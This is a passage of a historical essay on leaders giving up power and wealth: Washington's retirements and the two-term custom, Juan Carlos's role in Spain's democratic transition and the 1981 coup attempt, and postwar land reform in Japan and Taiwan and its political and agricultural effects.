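Washington had other reasons for wanting to leave office. Newspapers were attacking almost everything the government did, and he told the attorney general that no man living could run it if the abuse continued. The nephew who managed his estate was coughing up blood. But he stayed, and later explained that relations with foreign countries had been too critical for him to step down, according to Mount Vernon's *George Washington's Farewell Address*.

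By 1796 the nephew was dead and Washington was 64. Mount Vernon's *The Farewell Address* describes him as careworn, weary and frustrated by his political enemies. That year Thomas Paine, once an ally, published an open letter calling him cold and hypocritical, according to The New York Review of Books. In May, Washington sent the old draft to Hamilton, who rewrote most of it, and a Philadelphia newspaper published the result on 19 September.

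Washington's second retirement was more clearly voluntary than his first, because he could almost certainly have kept his power without a fight. The Constitution set no limit on the number of terms, the electors had chosen him unanimously twice, and most people assumed that he might remain president for life. The office he gave up was strong, although Congress and the courts limited what he could do. The federal government could now collect taxes, and when farmers in western Pennsylvania resisted a tax on whiskey in 1794, Washington called out 15,000 militiamen and ended the revolt with almost no casualties.

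Washington died in December 1799, so he gave up less than three years of a third term. But if the first president had died in office, Americans might have come to expect later presidents to serve for life as well.

Washington did not believe that every president should leave after two terms. In *Letter from George Washington to Marquis de LaFayette (1788)*, he disagreed with both Lafayette and Jefferson about the need for compulsory rotation. He saw no sense in excluding the person everyone thought best able to serve in "some great emergency". *What Washington Thought of a Third Term*, an old essay, finds only one passage that might suggest otherwise, a mention of rotation in the 1792 draft, and argues that he was describing the public's view. His letter to Madison supports this reading, because he wrote there that rotation might suit "their ideas of liberty and safety".

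Washington's refusal to run in 1800 also had nothing to do with term limits. He told the governor of Connecticut that people now voted for parties, and that his opponents would support a broomstick if their party nominated one. He did not expect to win a single vote from the other side.

Fatigue and political abuse seem enough to explain why Washington left the presidency in 1797. Conviction probably made the decision easier, since he thought constantly about the precedents he was setting and did not regard the office as his own. He also had no children, and some Americans were openly relieved, because a president with a son might have tried to found a dynasty.

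### Cromwell and Napoleon

Oliver Cromwell, who led Parliament's army in the English civil wars, refused the crown in 1657, but he ruled as Lord Protector until his death the following year and passed power to a son. Napoleon Bonaparte rose from first consul of France to consul for life and then emperor, and removing him "took a world war", according to *The Character Of George Washington*.

Both men had more to keep than Washington had in 1783, including a large army and a government that could pay it. Cromwell also had more to fear from leaving. He had signed a king's death warrant, and after the monarchy returned, its supporters dug up his body and hanged it. Washington could go home to a large plantation worked by enslaved people, in a country where he had few dangerous enemies. His character clearly mattered, but he also had less to lose by leaving.

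### The two-term custom

Later presidents made Washington's personal choice into a rule. Jefferson, who had favoured compulsory rotation from the start, left after two terms in 1809 and cited Washington's precedent. Ulysses Grant and Theodore Roosevelt both tried and failed to return for a third term after some years out of office.

Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom in 1940, when he won a third term while Europe was at war. He could have defended himself with Washington's argument about great emergencies. He won a fourth term in 1944 and died in office the next year. In 1951 the Twenty-second Amendment added the two-term limit to the Constitution.

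The two-term custom had lasted for 144 years without legal force. Politicians and voters enforced it by resisting presidents who wanted a third term, and it ended once a popular president had a persuasive reason to stay. A voluntary example can therefore restrain later leaders for a long time, but only while others are willing to insist on it.

### Which conditions were present

Safe exit was among the strongest of the seven conditions both times. Washington had property, honour and a home he had long wanted to return to, and he had no reason to fear trial or revenge.

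Washington's need for cooperation mattered most in 1783, because he could not have governed unless soldiers agreed to stay and the states agreed to provide money. In 1796 he still depended on public consent, but he already had it. Both times, he could expect his power to decline. In 1783 peace was going to dissolve the army whatever he did, and by the 1790s he was ageing and parties were beginning to matter more than his personal standing.

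Nobody was threatening to take either post from Washington. If anything, he would have created a threat by trying to rule through the army. He had only weak ways to commit himself to staying out of power. He could not easily reassemble an army once it had gone home, but nothing prevented him from accepting office again, and he did so twice.

Conviction and concern for his reputation both strongly motivated Washington, and they are hard to separate because he wanted to be famous for his virtue. His refusal of Nicola's idea and his restraint at Newburgh suggest that conviction mattered more in 1783, since he had not yet won any fame for resigning. By 1796 he had a reputation to protect, although he and his friends disagreed about whether leaving would help it.

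Washington gave up his own offices, so the loss was mostly his. But the officers and soldiers bore some of the losses from the peaceful outcome at Newburgh. He had privately warned Joseph Jones, a Virginia delegate, that officers would have to sell the certificates for their back pay to speculators for whatever they could get.

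## Juan Carlos and the end of Franco's regime

Unlike Washington, who gave up offices that other people had created and expected to fill again, Juan Carlos inherited a dictatorship from its founder, Francisco Franco. Franco won Spain's civil war in 1939 and ruled until he died on 20 November 1975. In 1969 he had named Juan Carlos as his successor, passing over the prince's father, Don Juan (Elcano Royal Institute, *King Juan Carlos, Spain’s extraordinary ambassador*). The Spanish parliament proclaimed Juan Carlos king two days after Franco's death.

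### What the king inherited

The new king had wide legal powers. Under the Fundamental Laws, which Franco used in place of a constitution, he commanded the armed forces, appointed the prime minister, signed laws and led the National Movement, the only legal political organisation. But Franco had also held a personal right to make laws without parliament, and that right ended with his death. The king had to choose each prime minister from a list of three names drawn up by the Council of the Realm, a body of seventeen senior regime figures. He also needed the Council's agreement to dismiss a prime minister.

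The Cortes, Franco's parliament, could block any change to the Fundamental Laws. Ordinary voters chose only about a fifth of its more than 500 members. Most of the others owed their seats to the official unions, local government or Franco himself. Many senior generals had fought for Franco in the civil war, and they accepted Juan Carlos largely because Franco had chosen him. Juan Carlos had also sworn twice, in 1969 and 1975, to uphold the principles of the Movement, which a 1958 law declared unalterable.

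Juan Carlos could therefore have continued the regime with little resistance from its institutions, but to end it legally he needed the help of people who had sworn to preserve it.

### From Arias Navarro to Suárez

The king at first kept Franco's last prime minister, Carlos Arias Navarro. But in December 1975 he made Torcuato Fernández-Miranda, a law professor who had been his tutor, president of both the Cortes and the Council of the Realm. Fernández-Miranda had worked out how the king could dismantle the regime without breaking his oath. The Fundamental Laws included a procedure for amending them, so a parliament that followed it could legally vote for a completely different system.

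Arias wanted a limited opening that would leave the regime's institutions in charge, and he had trouble achieving even that. d'Armengol (2026), in *De la llei a la llei o la pressió social*, discusses the Cortes debate of 8 and 9 June 1976 on a bill allowing political associations. The deputies passed the bill but delayed the change to the criminal code needed to make joining a party legal. A week earlier, the king had promised the US Congress that Spain would become a democracy. On 1 July he asked Arias to resign.

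Fernández-Miranda then steered the Council of the Realm into including Adolfo Suárez on its list of three candidates. Suárez was 43 and ran the National Movement as a government minister, and the other two candidates were better known. The king appointed him on 3 July. Europa Press' *Juan Carlos I, sobre su elección de Suárez como presidente* (2026) describes the choice as surprising and quotes the king as saying that Suárez embodied the "reform without rupture" he wanted. Franco's supporters saw Suárez as one of their own, and the democratic opposition was dismayed because it saw him the same way.

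### Why Franco's parliament voted for its own end

Suárez's Law for Political Reform had only five articles and a few temporary provisions. It replaced the Cortes with two chambers elected by all adults, though the king could appoint additional senators, up to a fifth of the number elected. The new parliament could change the constitution by an absolute majority in each chamber, followed by a referendum. Formally, the law was another of Franco's Fundamental Laws and did not repeal the existing ones.

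Spaniards often call the parliamentary vote the regime's harakiri, or ritual suicide. Yelo (2026), in *El falso harakiri de los procuradores franquistas*, considers the label false and examines the interests behind the deputies' votes. Many deputies had good reason to think they would survive politically. Europa Press' *Cincuenta años del trascendental informe de Suárez al 'Senado' franquista* (2026) describes how the government persuaded the National Council, the Movement's upper chamber, that the bill was an evolution of the regime. Suárez also met the senior generals in September and left them believing that he would not legalise the Communist Party. He later maintained that he had ruled out legalisation only under the party's existing statutes.

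Some of Franco's former ministers had formed a party, Popular Alliance, and expected to do well in an election. Its supporters in the Cortes wanted a system in which the largest party in each district took the seat. Suárez kept proportional representation for the lower house, but promised every province a minimum number of seats, which favoured conservative rural areas.

The procedure also helped the bill pass. Europa Press' *Medio siglo del 'harakiri' de las Cortes franquistas* (2026) emphasises persuasion, a fast-track timetable and a roll-call vote. The timetable gave opponents little chance to stall the bill in committee. Many deputies held public posts or hoped for one, and in the roll call each had to answer aloud in front of the government. The bill needed two-thirds of those present, and on 18 November 1976 it passed by 425 votes to 59, with 13 abstentions.

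The deputies were partly right about their prospects. Popular Alliance did badly in the next election, but Suárez's new party, the Union of the Democratic Centre, won it with many former regime officials among its candidates. Like the Asian ruling parties that conceded democracy while they were still strong, Franco's officials expected to do well under the new rules, and many did, though not always the ones who had expected to.

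### From the referendum to the constitution

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 1976 | The Cortes votes on the Law for Political Reform | 425 for, 59 against, 13 abstentions |
| 15 December 1976 | Referendum on the law | 94% yes on a turnout of about 78% |
| 9 April 1977 | The government legalises the Communist Party | No vote |
| 15 June 1977 | Election to the lower house, with 350 seats | Democratic Centre 165, Socialists 118, Communists 20, Popular Alliance 16 |
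| 31 October 1978 | Parliament approves the constitution | Lower house 325 to 6, with 14 abstentions; Senate 226 to 5, with 8 abstentions |
| 6 December 1978 | Referendum on the constitution | About 88% yes on a turnout of 67% |

The opposition had wanted a clean break, with a provisional government and a vote on whether Spain should remain a monarchy. It asked people to abstain in the first referendum, but most voted, and 94% of them said yes. *Se cumplen 50 años de la Ley para la Reforma Política* (Martín, 2026) presents this result as the decisive endorsement of the law that ended the dictatorship.

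Legalising the Communist Party was probably the most dangerous step, since many officers thought they had fought the civil war to destroy it. In January 1977 far-right gunmen killed five people at a Madrid office of labour lawyers connected with the party. The party's supporters held a large, peaceful funeral, which impressed many of the party's enemies. Suárez secretly met the Communist leader, Santiago Carrillo, the next month and legalised the party on Easter Saturday, when much of the political class was on holiday. The navy minister resigned. The army's senior council expressed revulsion but said it would obey. Within a week, the Communists accepted the monarchy and the national flag.

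The elected parliament assigned seven of its members, including a Communist and a former minister of Franco, to draft a constitution. Their text let the king represent the country and formally command its armed forces, but required a minister's signature for almost all his official acts. Juan Carlos signed the constitution on 27 December 1978.

Pérez Royo (2026), in *La Ley de Reforma Política*, takes a less favourable view of this process. He thinks the reform law was meant to stop the constitution from going further than the system born of the civil war would allow. He accepts that the constitution did go further, but says the Spanish people never had a genuine chance to make a constitution freely. His objection is strongest on the monarchy, because Spaniards could vote on it only as part of a package that also brought democracy.

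### The king's motives

The king says he acted out of a belief in democracy. His memoir, *Reconciliation*, went on sale in France on 5 November 2025, according to Macdonald and Laing (2025), and in Spain a month later. Orain's *O23, Franco or Sofia, among others, have been mentioned by Juan Carlos* (2025) quotes him as saying that he made his promise in Washington with pride because he knew he could keep it. His appointments support his explanation, since Fernández-Miranda and Suárez were well suited to ending the regime from inside. In April 1976, *Newsweek* reported that he considered Arias an "unmitigated disaster".

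Juan Carlos's earlier conduct is harder to interpret. In October 1975 he stood beside Franco at a rally in Madrid, days after the regime had executed five militants and while much of Europe was protesting the executions. He kept Arias in office for more than seven months. He would have had good reason to do both if he secretly favored democracy, but also if he was still undecided.

Another explanation is that he wanted to save the throne. His grandfather, Alfonso XIII, had accepted a military dictatorship in 1923 and lost his crown in 1931. More recently, Juan Carlos's brother-in-law, King Constantine II of Greece, had sworn in the officers who seized power in April 1967. He tried to overthrow them that December, failed and fled abroad. When democracy returned in 1974, 69% of Greek voters chose a republic. Juan Carlos had even weaker credentials, because he owed his crown to a dictator and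 his father still claimed it until May 1977. The Elcano Royal Institute says he knew that the monarchy could not become established without foreign approval.

Suárez provided some of the best evidence for this explanation. In a 1995 interview, part of which Spanish television did not broadcast until 2016, he said that foreign governments had wanted a referendum on the monarchy, but the government's polls showed the monarchy would lose. He said he had therefore put the king into the Law for Political Reform, so that people who voted for democracy would approve the monarchy too. Juan Carlos also asked the Shah of Iran for $10 million to help Suárez's party, as a contribution to strengthening the Spanish monarchy. His letter, from June 1977, appears in the published diaries of Asadollah Alam, the Shah's court minister.

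A third account mostly credits people outside the palace. Working time lost to strikes rose several-fold from 1975 to 1976. In March 1976 police killed five people while breaking up a strikers' meeting in the Basque city of Vitoria, and the killings badly damaged the government's claim to be reforming. The army had overthrown the dictatorship in neighbouring Portugal two years earlier. Spanish businesses wanted access to the European Economic Community (the forerunner of the European Union), which would not admit a dictatorship. Spain applied to join six weeks after the 1977 election.

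This pressure explains why the Arias government could not carry on as before, but it does not show that the regime was about to fall. The opposition had failed to remove Franco in 36 years, and its general strike of 12 November 1976, six days before the Cortes vote, did not stop the government's plan. Spain's army, unlike Portugal's, was still loyal to the old order. The opposition could make a half-hearted reform fail, but it could not impose a republic or a provisional government.

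The king probably acted mainly to save his throne, because strikes and European demands made refusing to democratize look increasingly dangerous for him. Conviction may have made him bolder or quicker than a purely selfish king would have been, but it is hard to find a decision between 1975 and 1978 in which helping democracy would clearly have hurt the monarchy. The transfer of power was largely voluntary, since he could probably have kept much more of it for some years, but doing so would have put his crown at risk.

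### Whose mistake it was

Treisman classifies Spain as a case of democratization by mistake. He defines a mistake as a choice that gives a regime a worse chance of survival than another feasible choice would have, and he thinks Franco and his associates made one when they handed future power to men who were not loyal to the system. Juan Carlos and Suárez then deliberately negotiated a democracy with the other parties, but Treisman argues that this choice became possible only after the earlier mistake. According to Treisman's *Online Appendix to “Democracy by mistake”* (2020), Spain's transition of 1975 to 1978 meets all eight measures he uses, so the case does not depend on an unusual definition of democracy.

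The king's memoir contradicts this reading. Air Mail's *Ay Caramba* (2025) reports that he told a French newspaper, "Why lie, if it was he who made me king", and said Franco had done so to create a more open regime. If that were true, Franco would have made no mistake. But a historian quoted in This is Beirut's *Memoirs of Juan Carlos Ignite Fierce Debate Over Franco* thinks the king is wrong to suggest that Franco expected him to bring democracy. Franco said in 1969 that he was leaving everything "tied up, and well tied up". The king also has a personal reason to think well of Franco. Ara's *Juan Carlos I defends Franco in his memoirs* (2025) quotes the king's boast that he never let anyone criticise Franco in his presence.

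Bad luck also weakened Franco's plan. He had made Admiral Luis Carrero Blanco prime minister in June 1973, largely to hold the future king to it. The Basque separatist group ETA assassinated Carrero six months later, and nobody of comparable authority replaced him.

The deputies of 1976 trusted the wrong people if they wanted Franco's system to survive, but many of them chose well if they mainly wanted to keep their careers, pensions and freedom. In October 1977 the new parliament passed an amnesty that released political prisoners and protected the dictatorship's officials from prosecution for abuses.

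### The coup attempt of February 1981

The army could still have reversed the transfer of power. Suárez announced his resignation on 29 January 1981 and repeatedly denied that the danger of a coup was the reason, although García Crespo notes in *Enero de 1981* that doubts remain. On 23 February, while the lower house was voting on his successor, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 armed Civil Guards into the chamber and took the deputies hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent out tanks. General Alfonso Armada, once the king's secretary, hoped to present himself as a rescuer and lead a coalition government.

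*Declassified documents in Spain lift shadow over former king Juan Carlos* (Spain in English, 2026) reports that the 1981 coup plotters objected to the legalisation of the Communist Party and to self-government for Spain's regions. *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years* (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, 2026) adds ETA's violence, an economic crisis and the army's declining influence.

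The king heard over the radio as the shooting began at 6:22 in the evening, according to his secretary general's notes. At 10:35 he instructed the regional army commanders to maintain the constitutional order, and shortly after one in the morning he appeared on television in uniform to condemn the coup. Tejero's men surrendered later that day, after about 18 hours. In 1983 the Supreme Court set the final sentences of Tejero, Milans and Armada at 30 years each.

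The transfer of power survived partly because it had been incomplete. The constitution gave the king nominal command of the armed forces, but the officers who obeyed him that night did so largely because they saw him as Franco's chosen successor and their own commander. In his memoir he says he telephoned all eleven regional commanders and found that half favoured joining the coup but were unwilling to defy him. They might have joined it if he had been only a ceremonial figure.

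Juan Carlos may have opposed the coup because he was a convinced democrat, or because he remembered what had happened to his brother-in-law in Greece. He gained from opposing it. The next day, an *El País* editorial, collected in *Anexo 1. Artículos El País 1981-2014* (2014), called him the constitution's most resolute and admirable defender, and that reputation protected the monarchy for three decades.

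### What the files released in 2026 add

All three leading plotters claimed to be acting for the king, so people suspected for decades that he had known about the coup or encouraged it. On 25 February 2026 the Spanish government published 153 secret documents about the coup, and they mostly support him. In one unsigned paper, the plotters say their first mistake was leaving "the Bourbon" free and treating him as a gentleman. Ara's *A group of coup plotters with links to Tejero* (2026) describes another document, from November 1980, which reports that one military faction planned to kill the king if he would not go along with a new regime. The files also show that he ordered Armada to be kept away from the palace during the coup. At least six intelligence officers knew of the plot in advance or helped with it.

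Other evidence is less flattering to the king. Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026) reports that the intelligence service later suspected him of meeting secretly with some of the leading plotters, including Milans, to keep the trial from damaging the Crown. BOE's *Orden PJC/125/2026* (2026) mentions a document, made public by Germany in 2012, that would fit this suspicion. It records a private conversation in March 1981 between the king and the German ambassador, who thought the king showed understanding, and even some sympathy, for the plotters. The two documents suggest that once the coup was over, the king cared about protecting the monarchy and keeping the army content, but neither shows that he supported the coup.

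The files contain no transcript of the king's calls to the regional commanders, so only his word supports the memoir's most dramatic claim, his estimate that half of them favoured the coup. Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* (2026) adds that calls intercepted from the parliament building are missing, and that the files reveal little new about the civilians who backed the plot.

It is also unclear how much the government still holds. La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain declassifies documentation on the attempted coup d'état* (2026) says the release covers everything found so far, but Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono report that it is about a quarter of what the government has located. In *Disgraced Juan Carlos wants to return from exile a hero*, Tremlett (2026) thinks the files vindicate the king but suspects that officials destroyed much of the archive long ago. He describes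 one document missing from the release, in which an informer claims that, days before Suárez resigned, the king left him alone with two generals who put their pistols on the table. This is hearsay, as Tremlett says, and the king has not commented on it.

### Which conditions were present

The need for cooperation was the strongest of the seven conditions. The king could not change the law without the Cortes or stay safe without the army. He also needed the opposition parties to accept the monarchy and European governments to accept Spain. The threat to his throne was real but not immediate, since he was more likely to lose it over several years than in a sudden revolution. He could also expect his inherited authority to decline, because the generals who respected Franco's wishes were growing old.

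The constitution was unusually binding on paper. Changing its central provisions takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, an election, another two-thirds vote and a referendum. But in 1981 it still depended on the army's obedience to the king. Conviction and concern for his reputation probably both influenced him, though neither is easy to separate from his interest in the dynasty.

The king gave up his own legal powers, but others lost something too. The regime's officials lost the Movement and their appointed seats, and the amnesty kept the dictatorship's victims from having their cases heard in court.

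Giving up power was much safer for Juan Carlos than for most heirs of dictators, because he could remain king. He kept the crown, a palace and a public income, and the constitution made the throne hereditary in his family. The rules that make the constitution hard to change protect the monarchy as well as democracy. He also had complete legal immunity as king, so, as Tremlett notes, Spanish courts could not have tried him for anything he did while he was on the throne. He abdicated in 2014 and moved to Abu Dhabi in 2020 amid a scandal over a $100 million payment from the Saudi royal family. He later paid more than €5 million in back taxes and fines. Swiss authorities investigated the Saudi payment but dropped the case for lack of evidence.

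## Land reform in Japan and Taiwan

The authorities who reformed landholding in Japan and Taiwan mostly gave away other people's land, and they risked much less than Juan Carlos, who gave up his own powers.

Tenant farming was widespread and expensive in both countries. About 70% of Japanese farmers rented some or all of their land and paid 50% to 70% of the crop for it, according to *Land Reform in Japan* by Williamson (1951), who had helped run the reform for the American occupation. Grad (1948), in an article with the same title, writes that tenants were so submissive because a landlord could evict them at will. Most also rented small plots from several landlords, so offending one meant offending them all. Landlords could also count on their tenants' votes, and some sat in parliament. In Taiwan, rents averaged 57% of the harvest in a 1948 survey, and tenants seldom had a written lease.

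### How the occupation got its law

The Japanese reform began as one junior official's private interest. Robert Fearey, who helped plan the occupation at the State Department, was bothered that nobody was planning anything for Japan's farmers. He spent evenings discussing it with Wolf Ladejinsky, an expert on Asian farming at the Department of Agriculture. In the MacArthur Memorial's *The Occupation of Japan* (1980), Fearey recalls that some colleagues feared a reform would reduce the food supply and open the way to communism, while others thought it would be more dangerous to leave the tenants as they were. In October 1945, before the department had decided, Fearey's memorandum reached General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation. MacArthur liked it and had his staff write the order he sent to the Japanese government in December.

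Japan's agriculture ministry had already drafted its own bill, which would have let resident landlords keep three hectares and transferred about 1.5 million of the country's 2.6 million rented hectares to tenants. The cabinet raised the limit to five hectares, which cut the land to be transferred to at most 0.95 million hectares, and members of the two parties that dominated parliament wanted exceptions even to that. Grad thinks they passed the bill that December mainly to appease MacArthur. *Process for the Approval of the Agrarian Land Reform Bill* (1945), a commentary in the newspaper Nippon Sangyo Keizai, likewise says the bill survived largely because the occupation's order supported it.

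MacArthur's staff found the law inadequate, and in March 1946 they rejected a second plan. In May they sent the ministry a list of changes. Parliament passed the resulting law on 21 October 1946, knowing that the occupation required it. Grad estimated that the new law would transfer slightly more than two million hectares.

The two laws are unusually good evidence of how much the outcome of a reform depends on who decides it. Politicians with close ties to landlords would have transferred less than half as much land as foreign officials who owed the landlords nothing.

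### How Japan's reform worked

Landlords who did not live in the same village as their land had to sell all of it. Resident landlords could keep an average of one hectare of rented land, or four on the northern island of Hokkaido. Farmers who worked their own land could generally keep three hectares, or more if their families could cultivate it without hired help.

The government bought the surplus land and resold it, usually to the tenant already working it, so few people had to move. More than 11,000 elected local commissions decided which plots to transfer. Each commission originally had five tenants, three landlords and two owner-farmers.

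Landlords had almost a year's warning before the final law passed, and many tried to evade it. The agriculture ministry estimated that they had demanded land back from tenants in 250,000 cases by June 1946. The law therefore required the commissions to base their decisions on who was farming each plot on 23 November 1945, the day newspapers first reported the plan. By July 1950 the government had bought about 1.9 million hectares of cultivated land. By then tenants worked 11% of Japan's farmland, down from 46%.

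The price averaged about 7,600 yen a hectare for rice paddy. Williamson says this was close to the market price when the government set it. Grad argues more convincingly that there was no lawful market to compare it with, because the government had frozen land prices in 1939. He mentions a Tokyo landowner who secretly sold fields for about ten times the official price.

Nobody seems to have planned for the price to be so low. In Grad's account, members of parliament paid little attention to the price because they expected landlords to sabotage the reform, and the occupation's experts saw no reason to help the landlords by intervening. Landowners in Hiroshima had asked to negotiate prices with their tenants, according to *Press translations [Japan]. Economic Series 0071* (1945). As inflation took hold, former owners demanded more. The government refused because paying more would have led every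 remaining landlord to hold out for a better price, and left those who had already sold with less than those who waited.

### Taiwan's three phases

Taiwan's government began by controlling rents, then sold land of its own, and only after that broke up private holdings.

| Start | Measure | Terms | Households affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Rent cap | Rent of at most 37.5% of the annual yield; written leases of at least six years | 302,000 by the end of 1949 |
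| 1951 | Sale of public land | Price of 2.5 times the annual yield, payable in crops over ten years | 139,688 |
| 1953 | Compulsory purchase of private land | Same price; landlords keep about three hectares of average paddy or six of dry land | 194,823 |

The rent cap made the government's later land purchases easier. Ladejinsky's *Agrarian Reform in Asia* (1964) explains that lower rents and secure leases made land a poor investment, so its price fell before the government bought any. Taiwan Today reports that landowners began to sell their land and invest in other businesses, while the income of middling tenants rose by 23% between 1948 and 1952.

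Taiwan's planners had also seen what inflation did to Japanese landlords. The government paid 70% of the price in bonds, which it redeemed over ten years in crops or at a value tied to crops, and the other 30% in shares of state-owned companies.

### One landlord and his tenants

A Japanese landlord who owned ten hectares of paddy in his own village and rented it all out would have kept one hectare and sold nine for about 68,000 yen, plus a subsidy of a few thousand. In November 1946, a month after the law passed, that would have bought a little over 300 bales of rice at the official price. By Grad's estimate of prewar rents, the nine hectares had brought in about 230 bales a year, so the landlord received the equivalent of around 16 months' prewar rent for them.

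But he received most of it in 24-year bonds with a fixed value in yen, and the official price of rice rose eightfold in the next three years. By November 1949 the whole sum would have bought about 40 bales, or two months' rent.

A tenant on one of those hectares used to hand over about 26 bales of rice a year in rent. He could now buy the land for 7,600 yen in 24 annual instalments at 3.2% interest, or about 460 yen a year. By late 1949 that was the price of about 16 kilograms of rice, a quarter of a bale. He also had to pay the land tax and irrigation costs that his landlord used to cover, but he was still far better off.

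The comparison with prewar rents somewhat overstates what the reform itself took from landlords, because the wartime government had already taken much of their income before the Americans arrived. During the war it made tenants deliver the landlord's share of the rice to the state, which then paid the landlord in cash. By the end of 1945 the state was paying landlords 55 yen for an amount of rice that earned the farmer who grew it 300 yen.

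A Taiwanese landlord with ten hectares of average paddy land did considerably better. He kept three hectares and sold seven for 2.5 times their annual harvest, or almost seven years' rent under the new cap. But Chiang and colleagues estimate that this was only about 32% of what the land was worth. They use the 1927 price of paddy land, about 6.6 times its annual yield, and allow for a 19% rise in harvests since the government set its standard yields: 2.5 / (6.6 × 1.19) = 0.32. The estimate is rough, partly because the rent cap had already pushed land prices down.

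The tenant paid for the land in instalments over ten years at 4% interest. The instalments took about 31% of the standard harvest each year, less than the 37.5% he could have owed in rent, and at the end he owned the land.

### The people who paid

Many of the people who lost land were not rich. More than two million Japanese owned less than half a hectare, and Grad thinks hundreds of thousands of them were landlords of a sort. A farmer who took a job in the city and rented his small plot to a neighbour counted as an absentee and was supposed to lose all of it, while a resident landlord with ten hectares could keep one.

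Kim and Wang note that nearly 100,000 of the roughly 140,000 hectares Taiwan's government took in 1953 had belonged to about 87,000 joint owners. Many were relatives who had kept family land together. On average each lost little more than a hectare, although the programme is famous for breaking up large estates.

Ladejinsky thought Taiwan's method of payment had worked well for everybody. By his figures, about 40% of the compensation went into industry and business, and landlords who kept their shares saw them rise sharply. Taiwan Today, a government publication, featured Hung Yuan, a former landlord who sold 30 hectares, opened a shop and said textiles paid him better than land had. But Ladejinsky had advised on the reform, and the government had an interest in publicising landlords who were satisfied with it. Chiang and colleagues point out that ordinary owners could not easily sell their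 bonds and shares, because Taiwan had no public market for either. Kim and Wang report that established local elite families soon acquired the shares, and that these families, not the compensated landlords, dominated the companies' boards.

### Winning the countryside from the communists

MacArthur's December 1945 order mentioned strengthening democracy and ending "feudal oppression", but not communism. Other evidence leaves little doubt that the reformers were thinking about communism. AFSA's *Wolf Ladejinsky* quotes MacArthur as later saying that no other occupation measure had done more than land reform to "cut the ground from under the Japanese communists".

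Ladejinsky came to Tokyo in December 1945 and became the reform's best-known advocate. Walinsky (1977), in his *Introduction* to Ladejinsky's papers, writes that Ladejinsky grew up in a Jewish town in Ukraine and watched Lenin win over the peasants by promising them land. He left in 1921 and later wrote about how the Soviet state took that land back. He believed that Asia's peasants would follow the communists unless somebody else gave them land or secure leases, but he also cared about the peasants for their own sake. In 1954 the American agriculture secretary nevertheless refused to employ him, calling him a security risk, and then had to apologise.

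Some of the other Americans had similarly mixed motives. *The greatest good for the greatest number*, a history of American land policy in Asia, argues that officials wanted to prevent communist revolts but also believed, as Thomas Jefferson had, that a country of small landowners was good in itself.

The Kuomintang's leaders were more openly concerned with survival. In February 1951 Chiang Kai-shek told senior party members to study the communists' methods and give them "a taste of their own medicine". Kim and Wang add that the party privately wanted easier access to rice for its army.

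### Whether land changed votes

If the strategy worked, conservative parties should have gained most where the most people received land. Chiang and colleagues tested this in 6,408 Japanese villages, towns and cities, where an average of 49% of households received land. Where that share was 24.5 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the two main right-wing parties' vote share in the 1955 election was 1.47 points higher and the Socialists' was 1.52 points lower. These estimates control for how each place voted in April 1947, before the land changed hands.

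That effect is small compared with the 13-point national rise in the right-wing vote between the two elections. The effect on the Communist vote was close to zero, but the Communists had won less than 3% of the vote in 1947.

Places with many tenants may have differed from others in ways that also affected how people voted. To deal with this, Chiang and colleagues used the share of flat land in each locality as an instrument, meaning something that should affect votes only through the reform. Flat land had historically favoured larger holdings and more tenancy, so flatter places had more land to redistribute. If flatness affected votes only for that reason, comparing how flat and hilly places voted shows the effect of the reform.

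By this method, an increase of one standard deviation in recipients raised the right-wing vote by about six points, or nearly nine with further geographical controls. These estimates are four to six times as large as the one from the simple comparison, though Chiang and colleagues call them somewhat larger. Either the simple comparison badly understates the effect, or flat places also moved to the right for other reasons, such as better transport or more trade. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

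A 1955 survey offers some support. Men whose fathers had been tenant farmers were about six percentage points more likely than other men to prefer the right-wing parties. The gap was about 11 points when Chiang and colleagues left out the sons of farmers who had owned their land. The survey did not record whether each father had received land.

In four Taiwanese elections between 1972 and 1980, the Kuomintang's vote share was about half a point higher for every additional 1% of households that had received land in 1953, and about 0.7 points lower for every additional 1% that had lost it. In the average township, 18% of households had received land and almost 10% had lost it, so the party gained about nine points from the first group and lost about seven from the second. The net gain of two points is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

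The Kuomintang won support where it gave land away, but it may not have gained many votes overall. It didn't need many, since it ruled under martial law and allowed no real opposition party. It probably cared more about preventing rural unrest than about winning a larger majority.

### Stability or gratitude

Chiang and colleagues doubt that new owners voted for conservative parties out of gratitude, because the Japanese Socialists had also supported the reform and a Socialist was prime minister for part of the time it was under way. Their case is stronger because, according to Grad's history, conservatives had tried to weaken the first bill. However, many farmers received their land in 1949, when the conservative Shigeru Yoshida was prime minister, and some may have been grateful to whoever was in office.

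Chiang and colleagues instead prefer the explanation that people with land to lose want stability and therefore support whoever is in power. They report that in Taiwanese surveys from the 1980s and early 1990s, people in townships where more households had received land were more likely to agree that opposition parties make politics chaotic, especially if they were 50 or older. The same people were no more enthusiastic about profits or the rich, so owning land does not seem to have made them believe in free markets.

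One weakness of the survey evidence is that Chiang and colleagues describe a scale running from 1 for strong agreement to 4 for strong disagreement, but treat higher numbers as agreement without saying that they reversed it. Another is that their evidence against gratitude comes from Japan, while their evidence for stability comes from Taiwan, where the Kuomintang was the only party anyone could have thanked. Stability is the better explanation for Japan, but both motives could have mattered in Taiwan.

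### Whether the reforms raised harvests

Taiwan's rice yields rose by more than 40% between 1950 and 1961, and many economists have credited land reform with much of the increase. Kim and Wang tested this claim by comparing about 250 townships, analyzing public and private land separately.

Kim and Wang measured the effect of selling public land using the share of each township that Japanese owners had held in 1941, because the government later confiscated that land and sold it. The sales raised rice yields by about 6% in the average township, at most a sixth of the total growth. Kim and Wang think yields rose because farmers on former sugar company land no longer had to grow sugar cane and could plant a second crop of rice.

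For private land, Kim and Wang compared townships with many holdings just above the three-hectare limit to townships with many just below it. Breaking up the larger holdings did not raise rice yields. It seems to have left many farms too small to support a family, and women in particular went to work in factories. Kim and Wang think fertiliser and better varieties of rice explain more of the growth. Fertiliser use per hectare nearly doubled over the same period, much of it with American help.

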